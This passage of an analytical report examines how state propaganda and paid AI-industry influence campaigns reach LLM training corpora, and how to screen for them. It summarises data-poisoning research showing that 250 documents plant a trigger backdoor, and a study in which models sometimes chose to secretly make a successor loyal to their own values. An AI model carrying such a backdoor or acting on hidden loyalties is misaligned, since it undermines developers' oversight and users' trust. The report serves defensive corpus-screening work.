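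DFRLab argues that such a concentration of propaganda will almost certainly skew future models' answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. The propaganda could have more influence on subjects that few others write about. Chinese state wording is similarly concentrated, and is far more common on some topics than the average suggests. But DFRLab did not test whether any model had learned from these pages. The model it used, Llama 3.1 405B Base, has a knowledge cutoff of December 2023, and most Pravda articles were published later.

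A larger count shows how much the total depends on which domains are searched. For the blog post *The Digital Poisoners*, Brandizzi, a researcher who has worked on training data, searched Common Crawl for 306 domains and found nearly 2 million documents from 2024 alone. About a third were in Slovak and another third in Ukrainian. Established newspapers in both languages have "Pravda" ("truth") in their names, so the count may include ordinary journalism. Brandizzi estimated that only 2.68% of the documents were "hardcore propaganda".

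He also found these domains in Nemotron, a filtered dataset from the chip company Nvidia. They were more common in its high-quality portion, at 30 documents per million, than in its low-quality portion, at 2 per million. He takes this as a sign that quality filters have difficulty catching subtle propaganda. But if the list did include real newspapers, the filters may simply have recognised professional writing.

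### Archived pages that a model did or did not reproduce

To test older material, DFRLab gave Llama the opening of a January 2023 article in which RT repeated the false biolabs story, and the model produced the rest almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023. This is good evidence that Llama trained on the text, but the text may have come from another site, since RT's articles are widely copied. DFRLab presents only this article and does not say how many others it tried, so the result does not show how much RT material the model memorised.

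By contrast, DFRLab could not get Llama to reproduce any content from Reliable Russian News, a site run by the Doppelgänger campaign, even though Common Crawl archived nearly 10,000 of the site's pages in 2023. Meta may have filtered the pages out before training, or Llama may have been trained on them without memorising them, since models can reproduce only a small part of their training data.

Other material is missing from Common Crawl's archive for technical reasons. Glassbridge is a group of Chinese public relations firms whose websites republish state media under other names. The sites load their articles with JavaScript, which Common Crawl's software does not run, so it saved the pages without their text. DFRLab checked several of the saved pages and found no articles.

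Press releases on the same sites loaded without JavaScript, so Common Crawl could archive them. Llama reproduced almost verbatim a press release about an Iraq War documentary by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN. Companies distribute press releases to many websites, so the model may have learned it from a copy other than Glassbridge's.

The table summarises how far researchers have traced each kind of material.

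| Material | In a web archive or corpus | Reproduced by a model |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese scripts and app articles | Wording overlaps with 1.64% of Chinese documents in CulturaX, a filtered corpus | Yes, many phrases and a few longer passages |
| RT's biolabs article | At least 17 copies in Common Crawl in 2023 | Yes, almost verbatim |
| English-language Pravda site | About 40,000 articles in Common Crawl by November 2025 | Not tested, because most articles are newer than the model |
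| Reliable Russian News | Nearly 10,000 pages in Common Crawl | No |
| Glassbridge news articles | Pages in Common Crawl, but no article text in those checked | No |

Of these materials, researchers have tested only the Chinese scripts for an effect on a model's answers through training.

### The dispute over "LLM grooming"

Public concern about Pravda grew mainly from tests of chatbots, which are built on large language models (LLMs). In February 2025, the American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, warned that the network seemed designed to influence chatbots rather than people, as Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reported. The organisation called this "LLM grooming".

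The following month, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, published a test of ten chatbots. According to the company's own account in the AI Incident Database, the test used 15 false narratives that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the false claims in about a third of their answers.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, dispute that interpretation. They argue that chatbots cite Pravda mostly when reliable sources have published little on a subject, a gap known as a data void. They also criticise NewsGuard for not releasing its full set of prompts, for using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and for grouping answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation.

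On 22 April 2025, researchers tested ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 from Manchester and Bern. From each city, they gave 13 prompts to four separate instances of each chatbot, which produced 416 answers in all. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Thirty-four (8%) cited a Pravda site, but only four of those used the link to support disinformation.

The two tests used different prompts and scoring rules, so the gap between a third and 5% does not show that chatbots had improved or that NewsGuard had miscounted. Both samples are also small. Alyukov and colleagues had 416 answers, but from only 13 prompts, and each chatbot tended to give similar answers to a repeated prompt.

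Their main evidence for data voids is that nearly all the Pravda citations came in response to narrow questions, such as detailed claims about laboratories in Armenia that mainstream media had not covered. If grooming had worked, they argue, chatbots would cite the network on a wider range of subjects. But an operator who floods the web would probably succeed first on subjects with little competition, and can also create a data void by inventing a story that nobody else has reason to report. The evidence suggests that Pravda had little influence on well-covered subjects. It cannot show whether the network was trying to influence chatbots, because they can give the same answer either way.

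The term "LLM grooming" is confusing because people use it for two processes. The Decoder, a technology news site, described it as the manipulation of training data. Sadeghi, who co-wrote the NewsGuard report, later defined it by what AI systems "retrieve and synthesize", which includes pages that a chatbot finds through live search. A developer can block a site's domain to stop a chatbot from retrieving its pages, but the block doesn't remove what a model has already learned from training on them.

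Live search can change a model's answers without changing the model. Li and colleagues tested this by giving four models state media articles before asking them about disputed territories such as Crimea. Articles from a country's state media shifted the answers towards that country's claims, especially when the articles were in English.

Retrieval is also the more likely explanation for the Pravda results from spring 2025. A chatbot that links to a Pravda article probably found it through search. Common Crawl had only 37 articles from the English-language site in November 2024, four months before NewsGuard published its test, so those articles are very unlikely to have produced the effect that NewsGuard reported. Developers may have collected more with their own crawlers, and the network's sites in other languages could have contributed.

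To find out whether Pravda has influenced models through training, researchers would need to turn off live search and test a model with a later knowledge cutoff. DFRLab's method of asking for the rest of an article works best on a large base model, one that its developer has not yet tuned for conversation. In April 2026, DFRLab said it had no model that was large, open and recent enough for the test.

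## What changes when the methods run on a training corpus

A researcher who has no suitable model to test can still search the training data. But most methods for tracking narratives were developed on collections of a few thousand to a few million texts, usually with an account or a date attached to each. A training corpus may hold hundreds of millions of web pages, with little information about who published them or when.

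### The cost of comparing everything

Richard and colleagues timed D3lta's edit-distance calculation on 1,000 short messages, which make about 500,000 pairs. One processor core compared them in 160 seconds, at a rate of about 3,125 pairs a second. Edit distance was the fastest of the five measures they tried, and another measure with similar accuracy took seven and a half hours.

A corpus of 200 million documents, roughly the size of the Chinese portion of CulturaX, contains 2 × 10¹⁶ pairs. At D3lta's speed, comparing them all would take

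2 × 10¹⁶ / 3,125 = 6.4 × 10¹² seconds

or about 200,000 years on one core. Web pages would take longer still. If they are ten times as long as the messages, the usual algorithm does 100 times as much work on each pair. Even a tool that wrongly matched only one pair in a billion would return 20 million false matches.

Developers use hashing to avoid nearly all of these comparisons. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a pipeline with three stages. Software first removes exact copies by comparing a hash of each document's content. MinHash then finds pairs that probably overlap, and only those pairs go through an edit-distance test.

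Finding repeated text takes little computation compared with training a model. On C4, Lee and colleagues used about 41.5 kilowatt-hours of electricity for MinHash, even with settings chosen for high recall. They estimated that training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same corpus used about 140 times as much. Their search for exact repeated passages took roughly 1,000 core-hours and produced an index of 1.5 terabytes.

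Newer methods need even fewer computing resources. *LSHBloom* (2024) replaces the usual MinHash index with Bloom filters, compact tables that record whether a value has probably occurred before. *Merlin* (2026) reports a twelvefold speedup from this change. But a Bloom filter does not record which document a value came from, so it can be used to delete duplicates but can't show an investigator which pages match each other.

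Comparing meanings takes more computation, because a model has to process every page. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (Alrashed and Orabona, 2025) estimates that scoring 300 billion tokens with a model would take about 8,000 hours on one graphics processor, at 10,000 tokens a second. At that speed, an embedding model would take about 2,700 hours to process 200 million pages of C4's average length, which a large developer could afford. Storage would also be manageable, since the embeddings would fill about 8 terabytes with 13 passages per page, as in *Specious Sites*, and 768 four-byte numbers per passage.

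Clustering the passages is harder. Hanley and colleagues took a day and a half to cluster 25.3 million passages, and this corpus would have about 100 times as many. On the same equipment, the job would take about five months if the number of clusters stayed the same, and about 40 years if it grew in proportion to the number of passages. A developer could divide the work among many machines, but it would probably be better to select pages on one subject first.

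Using a language model to compare claims is practical only for a short list of candidate pairs. Waight and colleagues paid about $250 to compare 64,677 pairs of articles, or 0.4 cents a pair. At that price, a billion pairs would cost nearly $4 million.

### What the shortcuts miss

If hashing doesn't select a pair of documents as possible duplicates, the pair never reaches the more careful test. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which presents a corpus of Polish texts from before 1918, sets the threshold for duplicates at a Jaccard index of 0.8, but its MinHash settings select a pair at that threshold only 77% of the time.

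Partial copies are a bigger gap. Deduplication removed 418 of the corpus's 298,102 documents. In a later check of 2,944 documents, about 6% still had at least half of their content in the training data.

Broder drew the relevant distinction in *On the resemblance and containment of documents* (1997). Resemblance is the Jaccard index, which asks how alike two whole documents are. Containment asks how much of one document appears in the other:

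C(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A|

A 300-word article reprinted in full on a 3,000-word page has a containment of 1 and a Jaccard index of 0.10. With 14 bands of 8 hashes, the chance that MinHash selects the pair as a candidate is about one in eight million. Most of the Chinese pages in CulturaX that matched state articles shared only passages with them, so a screen that relied on MinHash candidates would have missed many of these pages.

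For embeddings, the equivalent shortcut is approximate nearest-neighbour search. One common type of index links each embedding to some of its neighbours. A search starts at one point and keeps moving to whichever linked neighbour is closest to the query, so it visits only a small part of the collection. It can stop at a good match and miss the best one. The software also usually returns a fixed number of results. If a passage has 500 reworded versions and the analyst asks for the nearest ten, finding the other 490 takes further searches.

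### What a corpus leaves out

A social media dataset usually lists an account and a time for every post, and often counts of likes and shares. Web corpora generally have none of these. Richard and colleagues used creation dates and posting hours to confirm their groups of Venezuelan accounts, but no equivalent check is possible on a collection of web pages. Without engagement figures, analysts also can't prioritize the material that reached the most people.

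A crawl may preserve a page that its publisher later removed, but it misses anything posted and deleted between two visits. It also misses posts behind a login and messages in private groups, where an operator may have handed out the text.

Text extraction then removes technical evidence. The logo that led VIGINUM to TigerWeb was in the footers of archived pages, and analytics codes are in a page's source code. Extraction software is designed to discard both. A researcher who suspects a group of sites can look for this evidence in the raw crawl files, which keep the full code, but not in the finished corpus.

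Training corpora usually keep web addresses, which are the best substitute for accounts. Webis, a research group that studies web search, has published data on near-duplicate pages in Common Crawl and two other web collections. The data includes each page's address and the canonical address, which a site can use to mark the preferred version of a page. The canonical address helps to avoid counting an article twice when it has two addresses.

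Publication dates are much less reliable in a training corpus. Some web addresses contain a date and some pages print one, but publishers can backdate both. The crawl date shows only that the page existed by then. Suppose site A publishes a story in January, site B copies it in February, and the crawler reaches B in March and A in April. Anyone who sorted the pages by crawl date would conclude that A had copied B.

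Crawl dates are also too coarse for most tests of timing. *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) draws on 96 Common Crawl snapshots from summer 2013 to April 2024, an average of one every six weeks. The Chinese newspaper study required matching articles to appear on the same day, and studies of social media often look for posts minutes apart.

Repeated crawls can also inflate a count of copies. Common Crawl archived RT's biolabs article at least 17 times in 2023, but all of those captures came from one publisher. Some developers deduplicate each snapshot separately, so several captures of the same page can remain in the finished corpus.

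### Counting domains before deleting copies

Deduplication makes coordinated text harder to find because it deletes the repetition that analysts need to count. If 150 websites print one script word for word and another script appears in 50 reworded versions, the finished corpus may contain one copy of the first and all 50 versions of the second, so that the smaller operation looks 50 times as large as the larger one.

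It is useful to count a text's copies both before and after deduplication. The first count shows how widely publishers spread the text, and the second is closer to how often it will appear in training. A developer who screens only the finished corpus has no way to recover the first count.

The surviving copy may also come from a site other than the original publisher. The pipeline in the *Beam Model Technical Report* keeps whichever duplicate ranks higher for source priority and document quality. A text that first appeared on an obscure propaganda site could therefore survive only under the address of a better-known site that reprinted it.

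Deleting repeated passages within documents, as well as whole duplicate documents, removes still more evidence. Lee and colleagues found that 19.4% of the tokens in RealNews were part of an exact repeated passage. They warn that credit lines often repeat across documents, so this kind of deduplication could remove the attribution and leave the content. An investigator may then lose the innocent explanation for a match, such as a line crediting a news agency. *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applies such deletion to FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of 6.28 trillion tokens, so it is practical at the scale of a modern training corpus.

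A simple remedy is to record, before deleting anything, how many distinct domains carried each text. Penedo and colleagues did something similar with FineWeb2. They deduplicated it before filtering for quality and saved the size of each duplicate cluster with the document they kept, but they counted documents rather than domains. A page that stayed unchanged through all 96 snapshots could therefore have a cluster size of 96, the same as an article that 96 different websites each published once.

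Recording the domain of every page would take little storage. With an eight-byte code per page, a 200-million-page corpus would need 1.6 gigabytes. The codes would be worth keeping along with the total, because they show which sites repeatedly carry the same texts. The network methods developed for social media could then treat domains as accounts and texts as shared items. No published study appears to have tested this on a training corpus.

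Ardi and Heidemann, in *Precise Detection of Content Reuse in the Web* (2019), did something similar to find spam and link farms. They used hashing to discover unknown duplicates and find copies of known content, and looked for "bad neighborhoods" where copied pages were frequent. An influence operation that fills its sites with other people's news, as DC Weekly did, might also stand out, but so would a legitimate site that mostly prints agency stories.

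Domain counts have other weaknesses. Metric Media's 338 local-looking sites would count as 338 separate domains even though they have one owner, while a blogging platform may host thousands of unrelated writers under one domain. The count would also often miss lightly edited copies, because it would include only texts that the deduplication software matches. The highest totals would probably belong to boilerplate, such as a passage in C4 about downloading desktop wallpaper that occurs 40,340 times. A screen would have to exclude such material before anyone read the results.

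### Repetition as a sign of quality

Repetition makes investigators suspicious, but some corpus builders use it as a sign of quality. Alrashed and Orabona combined existing web datasets in Arabic, Turkish and Hindi, grouped near-identical documents with MinHash, and kept only documents that appeared in at least two of the datasets. The researchers treat each dataset's inclusion of a document as independent evidence that the document is good, because each dataset's creators had used their own filters.

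This reduced the Arabic text from 301 billion tokens to 54 billion. Small models were trained on equal amounts of text from each collection and compared on standard benchmarks.

| Language | Best single dataset | All datasets, deduplicated | Only documents in two or more datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.154 | 0.153 | 0.161 |
| Turkish | 0.194 | 0.203 | 0.204 |
| Hindi | 0.080 | 0.089 | 0.087 |

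The benefit of agreement is clear only in Arabic. In Turkish, nearly all of the improvement came from combining the datasets, and in Hindi, the stricter selection did slightly worse than the full mixture. ArabicWeb24, the best single Arabic dataset, also had some of the most distinctive content, since 93.8% of its documents remained after deduplication against the others. The researchers conclude that agreement is good evidence of quality, but that a lack of agreement is not evidence of poor quality.

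The votes are also less independent than they seem, because the datasets come mostly from overlapping web crawls. CulturaX includes data from mC4, the multilingual version of C4, so some of its agreement with C4 reflects shared sources.

This method could favour coordinated text, because each extra copy gives the text another chance to enter a dataset. Suppose each of five datasets includes any given page with a probability of 10%, independently of the others. A text on one website has an 8% chance of appearing in at least two datasets. If ten websites carry identical copies, the chance rises to 95%, though the text is no better. Real filters select mostly on language and formatting rather than at random, but a professionally written script should do well on both. The benchmarks would not reveal the problem, because they measure skills such as reading comprehension rather than whether a model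 has absorbed propaganda.

Repetition can also affect how often a model sees a text. After deduplication, Penedo and colleagues included some documents up to ten times, depending on how many duplicates each had. Their quality filters removed a larger share of the documents with no duplicates, and of those with the most, than of those in between, so they gave the highest weights to documents with a moderate number of copies. They also describe an earlier scheme by Tang and colleagues that would include a text with 50 duplicates five times. An operation that placed its script on 50 websites could benefit from either scheme, though neither team tested this.

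### Searching for a known text with FindMyText

When an investigator already has a seed text, most of these difficulties are smaller, and a reusable index makes each search fast. *FindMyText* (Olsen, Lison and colleagues, 2026) presents a free tool for such searches, designed mainly to find copyrighted material.

FindMyText hashes every run of four words into a number. It then slides a six-number window along the results and keeps the lowest number in each window as a fingerprint. Two documents that share a nine-word passage always have at least one fingerprint in common. The index records which documents contain each fingerprint and where it appears in them.

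A few shared fingerprints may be accidental, so FindMyText also compares their positions. If a copied passage begins at character 500 of the seed text and character 4,200 of a web page, each of its fingerprints should appear about 3,700 characters later in the page than in the seed text. The tool looks for chains of at least five fingerprints that are close together and have nearly the same offset. Unrelated text around the passage does not affect the result.

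Olsen and colleagues tested the tool on Wikipedia articles, scientific papers and 50.7 million English web pages. For each collection they made 1,000 positive examples, in which about half a page of a document, with small formatting changes, appeared among unrelated text. They also made 1,000 negative examples by reordering, paraphrasing and interrupting a document until no shared passage was longer than a sentence or two. At a threshold that found 99% of the positives, precision was at least 98% in all three collections. Counting shared fingerprints gave a precision between 51% and 76%.

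These are excellent results for finding copied passages, but an investigator tracking a narrative would want to find many of the paraphrases that count as negatives in the test. An embedding search, which the researchers tried only on Wikipedia, ranked nearly all the negatives above the positives. It is therefore a poor detector of copying, but a tool for finding reworded text should rank passages this way.

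The test gives less evidence about what happens when an editor replaces words. One replacement can break a chain, because it alters four overlapping runs. Five fingerprints typically span about 18 words, so FindMyText probably needs an unaltered stretch of roughly that length. A 600-word article with one word in ten replaced at random would still contain about nine such stretches. FindMyText should therefore find it, while typical MinHash settings would almost always miss it. With one word in four replaced, the article would contain fewer than one such stretch on average.

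Speed is not much of an obstacle. One core can fingerprint a million characters in about 0.15 seconds, so 200 million pages of 2,000 characters each would take about 17 core-hours, plus the time to build the index. A search of the 50.7 million web pages took 0.45 seconds on a 64-core machine. Running the roughly 622,000 Chinese seed texts one after another against a collection of that size would take a little over three days.

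SoftMatcha 2 (2026) tolerates more changes in wording. It represents words as vectors, so a search can match a phrase even after someone has replaced a word with a similar one, or added or deleted a word. Its developers report searching trillion-token corpora in under 0.3 seconds. The tool would suit searches for short signature phrases, such as those that Waight and colleagues drew from Chinese scripts. It would probably still miss a completely reworded sentence.

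### Which methods transfer

The table assumes a corpus of about 200 million web pages. Costs without a named source are estimates based on the figures above.

| Method | Input | Does a corpus supply it? | Cost | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MinHash matching | Page text | Yes, before deduplication | 41.5 kWh for C4 (Lee and colleagues) | Transfers for near-identical pages |
| Edit distance | Pairs of texts | Yes | 200,000 core-years for all pairs | Useful only on pairs already selected |
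| Seed search by fingerprint | Known texts and page text | Yes, if the investigator has seeds | 0.45 seconds per search of 50.7 million pages (Olsen and colleagues) | Transfers well for copied passages |
| Signature phrases | Distinctive phrases and page text | Yes | Under 0.3 seconds per search (SoftMatcha 2) | Transfers, but people must check for common formulas |
| Embedding and clustering | Passages, ideally in date order | Text yes, order rarely | 2,700 processor-hours to embed, and far more to cluster | Practical on a chosen subject |
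| Claim comparison by a language model | Pairs of articles | Yes | About 0.4 cents per pair | Practical for a short list |
| Networks of shared items | Which publisher carried which text | Only if developers record domains before deduplication | Low once recorded | Promising but untested |
| Timing and order of publication | Reliable publication times | Rarely | Low | Mostly does not transfer |
| Account behaviour and engagement | Profiles, posting histories, likes and shares | No | Not applicable | Does not transfer |
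| Technical links between sites | Page code, server and registration records | Code only in the raw crawl, records elsewhere | Mostly an investigator's time | Follow-up on suspected sites |

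## Screening for coordinated narratives about AI

Developers can search a training corpus for known texts, or cluster its passages on a particular subject. AI is a natural choice, because a model may learn how to behave partly from what people write about AI. Shallow Review's *Hyperstition studies* describes this as a feedback loop, in which stories about AI systems become training data and shape how later systems behave. If the loop is real, anyone who publishes enough text about AI could influence the models as well as the public.

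### Does writing about AI change a model?

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four language models from scratch and varied the text about AI in the training data. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on about 550 billion tokens. One was trained on ordinary web text. Another was trained on web text after a blocklist had removed most discussion of AI, along with negative portrayals of other non-human minds. The remaining two were trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the training data. One model's synthetic documents described AI systems that behaved well in high-stakes situations, and the other's described systems that behaved badly.

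The researchers then gave each model thousands of questions with two possible actions. In one question, the model must design its successor and can either make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the model's own values. The researchers count secret loyalty as misaligned, meaning it conflicts with the developers' intentions. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from articles and textbooks about AI safety. The synthetic documents covered the situations in the questions based on articles, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per question, but no documents covered the questions based on textbooks.

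The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. Post-training is the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Ordinary, plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% | 27% |
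| Ordinary, plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% | 13% |

The comparison between the first two rows matters most for screening because it concerns text that people had already put on the web. Removing that text reduced misaligned choices, but the blocklist also removed neutral and favourable discussion, so the result doesn't show that criticism of AI was responsible. Guessing would score 50%, and the model trained on ordinary text did not score far from that. It was also the most likely to choose an answer because of its position. The researchers averaged over both orders, so a model that always picked the first answer would also score 50%. Some of the gap may therefore reflect how well each model handled the questions.

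Post-training narrowed the gap from 14 percentage points to 4. The gap was about 6 to 10 points when the prompt described the model as an AI assistant. The documents about well-behaved AI had a larger and more lasting effect, although they closely resembled the test questions. Stories with kind AI characters in ordinary plots were much less effective.

The documents about badly behaved AI had a less consistent effect. They did not change the answers to the textbook questions, and after post-training the model trained on them did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to correct in post-training. But when they added such documents only at the very end of pretraining, the model chose the misaligned action almost three quarters of the time before post-training and 46% of the time after it.

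Outside operators would struggle to reproduce these conditions. Each set of synthetic documents contained about 7.5 million texts, and even the late-stage version used the equivalent of several hundred thousand. Operators also can't normally get a developer to train on their pages last. The experiment did not test coordination, so it does not show whether a hundred versions of one message affect a model more than a hundred independent opinions do.

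The models were small by current standards, and the researchers trained each version only once. They also did not use reinforcement learning in post-training, although leading developers do. Their results are a good reason to find out what a corpus contains about AI, but a weak basis for predicting how a particular campaign would affect a commercial model.

### What 250 poisoned documents did

People who worry about small campaigns often cite *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). In its experiments, 250 planted documents could install a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger.

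Most of the planted documents began with a short piece of ordinary text, and all contained the trigger followed by several hundred random tokens. After training, the models produced gibberish when the trigger appeared and normal text otherwise. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though those 250 made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

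The models learned to produce nonsense after a rare string of characters. The researchers did not test whether planted documents could change a model's opinion on a subject. Other text in the corpus is unlikely to show a different continuation for such a rare string, but a claim that regulating AI would help China, for example, has to compete with everything else people have written about regulation. Shifting a model's answer on a subject like this could take far more than 250 documents, and the number could depend on how much competing text there is.

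In a smaller experiment, the researchers planted a trigger that made a model switch from English to German. This effect weakened as they kept training the model on clean text. They did not test whether any of the pretraining backdoors would survive realistic post-training.

DFRLab cites the study as evidence that 250 malicious documents can compromise the answers of very large models, and adds that only a full retrain can remove harmful content. Both statements overstate the results. Screening for narratives would also be the wrong defence against this attack, because the planted documents contain no claims to detect.

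### Paid posts, disguised news and sockpuppets

In November 2026, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* reported that more than 80 influencers on X had probably been paid to promote articles about AI. It identified at least two dozen campaigns, each promoting a different web address. Most attacked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke" or supported the Trump administration's position on China and AI chips. Only three of the promoted articles took a cautious or pro-safety view of AI.

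Shortened links are strong evidence that one company organised the posts, but weaker evidence of who its clients were. The links passed through a tracking address, mycreator.studio, before reaching an article, and many arrived with a tag naming the marketing company Urban Legend as the source of the visit. One post disclosed that it was an ad and named Build American AI, an advocacy group for the industry. Most of the posts disclosed nothing, and Urban Legend declined to comment. Radauskas (2026), in *Paid influencers pushed Nvidia’s China chip sales while attacking AI critics*, describes the promotion as alleged.

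Text extraction would probably remove the tracking links, but it could keep the promoted articles, which can be used as seeds when searching for matching text. A match with one of them would not by itself show that the publisher was involved in the promotion.

Build American AI also campaigns openly. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported its plans for a multimillion-dollar advertising campaign in favour of federal rather than state regulation. The group is an offshoot of Leading the Future, a super PAC (a US political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums independently of candidates).

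The AI industry's money can also fund messages about other subjects. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examined more than 300 online video ad campaigns for and against election candidates. One ad praised a Utah Democrat for having fought MAGA, Donald Trump's political movement, while another called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". A screen that selects passages about AI would miss lines like these. That is reasonable if the purpose is to study narratives about AI, but such a screen can't measure the industry's political influence.

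Acutus is a more useful case for screening web text because it published whole articles. Model Republic's *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* began with an interview request from "Michael Chen", a supposed reporter nobody could find. Landymore reports in *AI Agents Linked to OpenAI Are Pretending to Be Human Journalists* that an AI detector classified 97% of the site's articles as fully or partly machine-written. The site's code also contained instructions for an "AI interviewer". Some of the articles attacked critics of the AI industry.

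The initial evidence linking Acutus to Leading the Future was circumstantial. For example, four posts on X linked to the site, and two were by the head of a public relations firm that worked for a company run by one of the super PAC's founders. Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It’s Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC* quotes the super PAC's reply that a vendor had used the platform without the super PAC's knowledge and no longer worked for it. This confirms a connection through the vendor, but not that the super PAC directed the articles.

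*A Pro-AI Super PAC's Secret Meme Sockpuppets* (Lorenz and Johnston) linked Build American AI to accounts on opposite sides of the AI debate. The account "Doomers are dumb" mocked people who warn about AI, while "Jonathan Doomer" claimed to be one of them. Both began posting about AI on the same day, though timing alone would be weak evidence of coordination. A stance classifier would put the two accounts in opposing camps, so a screen should not assume that an operator always takes the same side.

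Johnston also wrote the Acutus investigation, and Model Republic belongs to his organisation, the Midas Project, an AI industry watchdog. These reports are therefore not independent of one another. Researchers who want to use them as labelled examples should check the underlying links and archived pages themselves.

The clearest available example of state messaging about AI was published openly. People's Daily Online's *From dark money campaigns to official narratives* (2026) accuses the United States of hyping a "China AI threat". The article is a good seed for finding reprints of an official Chinese position, but a single article in a state outlet is not evidence of a covert campaign. DFRLab's audit of Common Crawl searched for material from known state-linked networks rather than for narratives about AI, so it can't show how common state campaigns about AI are.

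### Stories written for models to read

Some projects openly publish text so that models will learn from it. One example is Silverbook's *Flood the internet with stories about AI being nice*. The project's first progress report, *Silicon Morality Plays*, announced five thousand AI-generated novels that star a friendly, helpful AI and that anyone can download.

The project next planned stories about an angelic being represented by a symbol, to avoid what models had already learned about AI. *Special Persona Training* describes the results as too repetitive for people to enjoy but not repetitive enough for ideal training. The author also writes that he is now "a bit more pessimistic" about alignment fiction. Tice and colleagues used stories from Silverbook's team in some of their experiments, so their weak results for fiction are directly relevant to this approach.

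*Make the future non-human beings deserve* invites the public to generate essays and stories about AI systems that protect animals and digital minds. The organisers, CaML and Sentient Futures, plan to offer the texts directly to AI companies as training data. Many people supply the prompts, but one site generates the texts, so a shared style across the texts would not mean the contributors had copied one another.

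The cases differ in what they give an investigator to search for.

| Material | Coordinated? | Covert? | Usable as seeds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban Legend promotions | Yes, according to the tracking links | Mostly | Yes, the promoted articles |
| Build American AI's advertised campaign | Yes | No | Yes, if someone transcribes the ads |
| Acutus articles | Produced by one automated site | Yes | Yes, mainly for comparing claims |
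| The two "doomer" accounts | Probably | Yes | Poor, because the posts are short |
| People's Daily Online article | Official outlet, no wider campaign shown | No | Yes, for finding reprints |
| Silverbook's novels | Yes | No | Yes, a downloadable collection |
| Stories about non-human welfare | Yes | No | Yes, once the organisers release them |

The novels are the easiest to search for and the least in need of exposure, but they can be used to test whether openly planted text reaches a corpus. From a match, a developer would also learn that it was about to train on stories written to be trained on, which it might want to do deliberately or not at all.

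### Repetition that has an innocent explanation

People have written about AI for decades, and they reuse the same stories and phrases. A screen would flag much of this material unless its designers prepared for it.

| Repeated material | Why it would match | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Open letters, such as the 2023 call to pause the training of powerful AI systems | Many sites print the same text | A public original with named signatories |
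| Press releases about new models | Many outlets use the same wording within hours | A credit to the company or newswire |
| Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics | The wording is famous and almost fixed | Whether the surrounding text makes different points |
| The paperclip thought experiment, in which an AI told to make paperclips consumes the world's resources | Writers retell the same unusual story | Publication over many years, with different conclusions |
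| Chatbot boilerplate, such as "As an AI language model" | The phrase appears on pages about every subject | Whether the author is quoting a chatbot or has pasted its output |

An open letter is coordinated because its signatories agreed to support the same text. Flagging it would therefore be correct, although an investigator looking for covert influence would rightly set it aside. The paperclip-maximizer story usually spreads without coordination, but a campaign could also use it.

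Designers could keep a list of such formulas and ignore them when calculating similarity, but they should still screen the pages that contain them. Otherwise an operator could avoid the screen by opening each article with Asimov's laws.

### A screen from start to finish

In this invented example, a developer wants to screen a corpus of 200 million pages, roughly the size considered in the transfer table, for narratives about AI. No published study appears to have run such a screen.

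The developer begins by selecting passages about AI. Tice and colleagues' blocklist flagged 9.3% of their pretraining data, a share that would amount to 18.6 million pages here. A broad list is useful at this stage because later steps can discard irrelevant pages but can't recover missing ones. The developer should still read a sample of the rejected pages, because an article may discuss "automated decision systems" or name a chatbot without mentioning AI.

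If each selected page has two relevant passages, about 37 million passages remain. Clustering them would take a little over two days on the equipment that Hanley and colleagues used for unreliable news sites, assuming a similar number of clusters.

The developer searches for the seed texts before clustering. This search should also run before deduplication, which would delete copies. A fingerprint search can find passages copied from the promoted articles, and embeddings can help find possible rewordings of Acutus stories. A person then has to remove reports that only quote the campaign from the results.

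The developer then clusters the passages that did not match a seed and splits any cluster that covers a broad topic. For example, an argument that AI will destroy jobs should not share a cluster with every other article about employment.

The next measure is the number of distinct publishers. Popular Information's *Senate Republicans launch network of fake news sites* describes at least six sites, including Alaska Navigator and Ohio Pulse, that belonged to the political group One Nation. If all six carried the same article about AI, the developer should count one publisher. The case also shows that page dates can be unreliable. Alaska Navigator's domain dated from March 2026, but the site displayed an article dated January, which its operators had added with a tool for generating dummy content.

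Popular Information found the owner through disclosures on Meta ads. Those disclosures would not be in the corpus, so the developer may have to look elsewhere before merging sites. The developer would still need to do this work after blocking the sites of known propagandists, because official and news domains accounted for only about 12% of the pages that matched Chinese state text.

The next step is to rank the clusters. For example, one cluster might contain the same article on 40 sites, 35 of which credit a news agency. Another might contain reworded versions of a claim, with no stated source, on 12 sites that also share eight other obscure stories. The second cluster should be reviewed first, even though it is smaller. Clusters should rank higher if their sites have hidden common ownership or if they match a seed, and lower if they credit a source. Hostility to AI should not affect the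 rank, because it is an opinion and not evidence of coordination.

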